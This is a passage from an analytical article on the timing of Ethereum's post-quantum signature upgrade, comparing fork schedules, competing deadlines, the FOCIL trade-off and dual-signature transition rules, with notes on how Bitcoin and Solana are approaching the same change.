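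The Foundation calculated how often developers would have to release forks if Glamsterdam launched in December 2026. Finishing L* by December 2029 would require a fork every 7.2 months, a pace the Foundation called "quite aggressive". Finishing in K* would allow nine months per fork, and the minimum protection in J* would allow twelve.

That start date is already unrealistic, because the Hoodi test network was not due to switch to Glamsterdam until 15 December. The table below assumes Glamsterdam reaches the main network in March 2027.

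| Fork | Main step towards the upgrade | A fork every 6 months | Every 10 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegotá | Frame transactions | September 2027 | January 2028 | March 2028 |
| I* | Key registry | March 2028 | November 2028 | March 2029 |
| J* | Minimum protection | September 2028 | September 2029 | March 2030 |
| K* | Full protection, if moved forward | March 2029 | July 2030 | March 2031 |
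| L* | Full protection, as first planned | September 2029 | May 2031 | March 2032 |

From the Merge to Fusaka, major forks came a little under ten months apart on average, and Glamsterdam will arrive more than a year after Fusaka. At a ten-month pace, Ethereum would have the minimum protection but not full protection by the end of 2029. Developing several forks at once, as the Foundation plans, can save time only if there are enough people to test them all.

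### The rival dates

Ethlabs proposed the earliest date, 2027. Its pqai27 plan aims to make Ethereum "pqai-ready" that year, with post-quantum votes and a way for every account to adopt post-quantum signatures. A later stage, "pqai-scaled", would restore or increase the network's capacity. According to Basis Desk, Ethlabs argued that others had already brought their deadlines forward, with the US government moving its target from 2035 to 2030 and Google aiming for 2029. It also cited an unreleased OpenAI model that had found and patched about 1,000 flaws in Linux, which most servers run.

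The OpenAI example is good evidence of the need for better software security, but weak evidence about when elliptic curves might fail.

The proposal is also incompatible with the existing order of forks. If Glamsterdam launches in March 2027, developers would have to finish three forks in the remaining nine months of the year to reach the minimum protection. They would need to combine steps, and validators would have months rather than years between registering keys and using them. In August, Drake's preliminary date for a production-ready version of leanVM, the merging software, was also 2027, so Ethereum would have to rely on it almost as soon as it was ready. The goal for accounts is more realistic because frame transactions are already planned for Hegotá.

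At Devcon on 3 November, Drake hoped for a full post-quantum and post-AI transition by December 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s 2029 Quantum Target Is Separate From Drake’s Broader 2028 Hope* (2026). That is later than Ethlabs' date and a year before the Foundation's deadline, although Drake's goal covers more than the Foundation's. The transition would come only at the end of the period in which he saw a risk from AI.

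Basis Desk wrote in its article on pqai27 that the Foundation had moved its target from 2029 to 2028, but its article on the November announcement still gave 2029. In the pqai27 article, Basis Desk may have reported Drake's hope as the Foundation's policy.

The Foundation said its December 2029 deadline was "non-negotiable" until the review in January 2027. If the Foundation takes AI into account in that review, it could reasonably bring the deadline forward even if quantum hardware has made no progress.

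### The revised roadmap and what Ethereum would postpone

Buterin gave no date for completing the change to validators' signatures when he described the reworked roadmap on 6 December, according to *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum* (Maldonado, 2026). An exact date would be hard to justify before large tests have succeeded, but staking companies, wallet makers and bridge operators need some idea of when to have their own software ready. A date for the registry would help, because the registry depends on far less unfinished research than the signature change.

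Two features of Hegotá were already in question:

- **Quick slots** would shorten the 12 seconds between blocks, so that payments enter a block sooner.
- **FOCIL** (fork-choice enforced inclusion lists) would let several validators list transactions that a block must include, which makes censorship harder.

Ethlabs decided to withdraw its quick-slots proposal from Hegotá and put the effort into pqai27. The choice is easy to defend because shorter slots would leave even less time for proving and merging votes.

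FOCIL is harder to give up. Ethlabs suggested including it only if Ethereum could still meet the 2027 target. Ethlabs worried that FOCIL could cause delays and might not work with merged user signatures or a post-quantum version of today's voting system. Leaving it out might also let developers launch frame transactions sooner.

The Foundation had taken the opposite position in September. It called FOCIL the centrepiece of Hegotá's changes to the consensus layer and wanted to launch it together with frame transactions. It also planned to extend FOCIL's protection to private transactions. Postponing FOCIL would therefore delay protection for people whose payments block builders leave out, such as users of privacy services.

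But FOCIL also takes time from the researchers and client developers who have to prepare I* and J*. Postponing it is probably worthwhile if the client teams find that this would bring the registry forward by several months. If it would save only a few weeks, Ethereum would give up a useful protection for little gain.

EconoTimes reported that there was still no agreement on pqai27's priority in mid-November. The December announcements strengthened the case for moving faster but did not settle which features should wait.

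### Moving too late or shipping flawed cryptography

a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* argues that people often exaggerate how soon quantum computers will be able to break cryptography, and that calls for an urgent, wholesale switch overlook the risks of moving too early. The argument is a fair warning about immature code. But it depends on a quantum attack being far off, so it is weaker against a mathematical attack that could run on existing computers.

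How quickly each part of the upgrade should launch also depends on how much damage a flaw in it could do. A bug in the registry does little damage if developers find it before anyone votes with the new keys. A flaw in an optional account signature endangers the people who have adopted it. A flaw in the software that merges votes could let someone forge most validators' votes. It makes sense to launch the registry and optional account signatures first, and to test the merging software for longer.

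The rules during the changeover matter as well. The registry proposal leaves open whether Ethereum should support BLS and leanXMSS at the same time. It could let validators use either signature, or require both on every vote. The effects would be very different:

| Signature required on a vote | If elliptic curves fail | If a bug lets somebody forge the new proofs | If a bug makes nodes reject valid new signatures |
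|---|---|---|---|
| BLS only | Forged votes | No effect | No effect |
| Either one | Forged votes | Forged votes | BLS votes still count |
| Both | Protected | Protected | Finality stops |
| leanXMSS only | Protected | Forged votes | Finality stops |

Accepting either signature is most convenient for validators but protects least against forgery. Requiring both would protect Ethereum unless both systems failed. A combined BLS signature is only 96 bytes, so keeping it would add little to the size of a block.

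Client teams would have to maintain both systems for longer, and a bug in either could interrupt finality. But developers can end an interruption by fixing the software, while forged votes could finalise a false history and cost honest validators their deposits. If the extra complexity proves manageable, requiring both kinds of signature would let Ethereum use the new ones earlier without relying on them alone. Developers could remove BLS once the new software had run reliably on the live network.

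### How Bitcoin and Solana are deciding

Bitcoin has less to replace than Ethereum. Its miners compete using a hash function, so it has no validator signatures to combine, and it has no blob commitments. Its developers mainly need a new signature scheme for payments and a way for owners to adopt it.

Agreeing on one may take longer, because Bitcoin has no organisation that plays the Foundation's role and its users are wary of changes to the rules. Taproot, which introduced a new type of signature, took nearly four years from its first public proposal in January 2018 to its activation in November 2021. If the drafts that developers plan to finish by the end of January 2027 took as long, they would take effect in late 2030. The sense of urgency could shorten the process. Torpey reports that on 7 December the Bitcoin Security Consortium, whose members include Coinbase and the investment company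 Strategy, offered to help fund, review and test the proposals.

Solana, a faster blockchain with far fewer validators, set a much earlier date. Its developers were aiming to protect users' assets from quantum attacks by March 2027, according to *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (Baird, 2026). This goal is narrower than Ethereum's because protecting assets does not necessarily include replacing validators' signatures.

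Solana can also coordinate more quickly. In August 2024, its developers privately gave validators a fix for a serious flaw and told the public only after most of the network had installed it. This speed helps in an emergency, but users have to trust a smaller group. Solana also has fewer independent clients than Ethereum, so a bug in one is more likely to affect much of the network.

Baird also reports that Zcash developers planned to launch quantum-resistant signatures in December and that BNB Chain planned to begin deployment on a test network in January. If these networks meet these dates, Ethereum's developers will see how well such signatures work for real wallets and users before they have to settle the details of Ethereum's.
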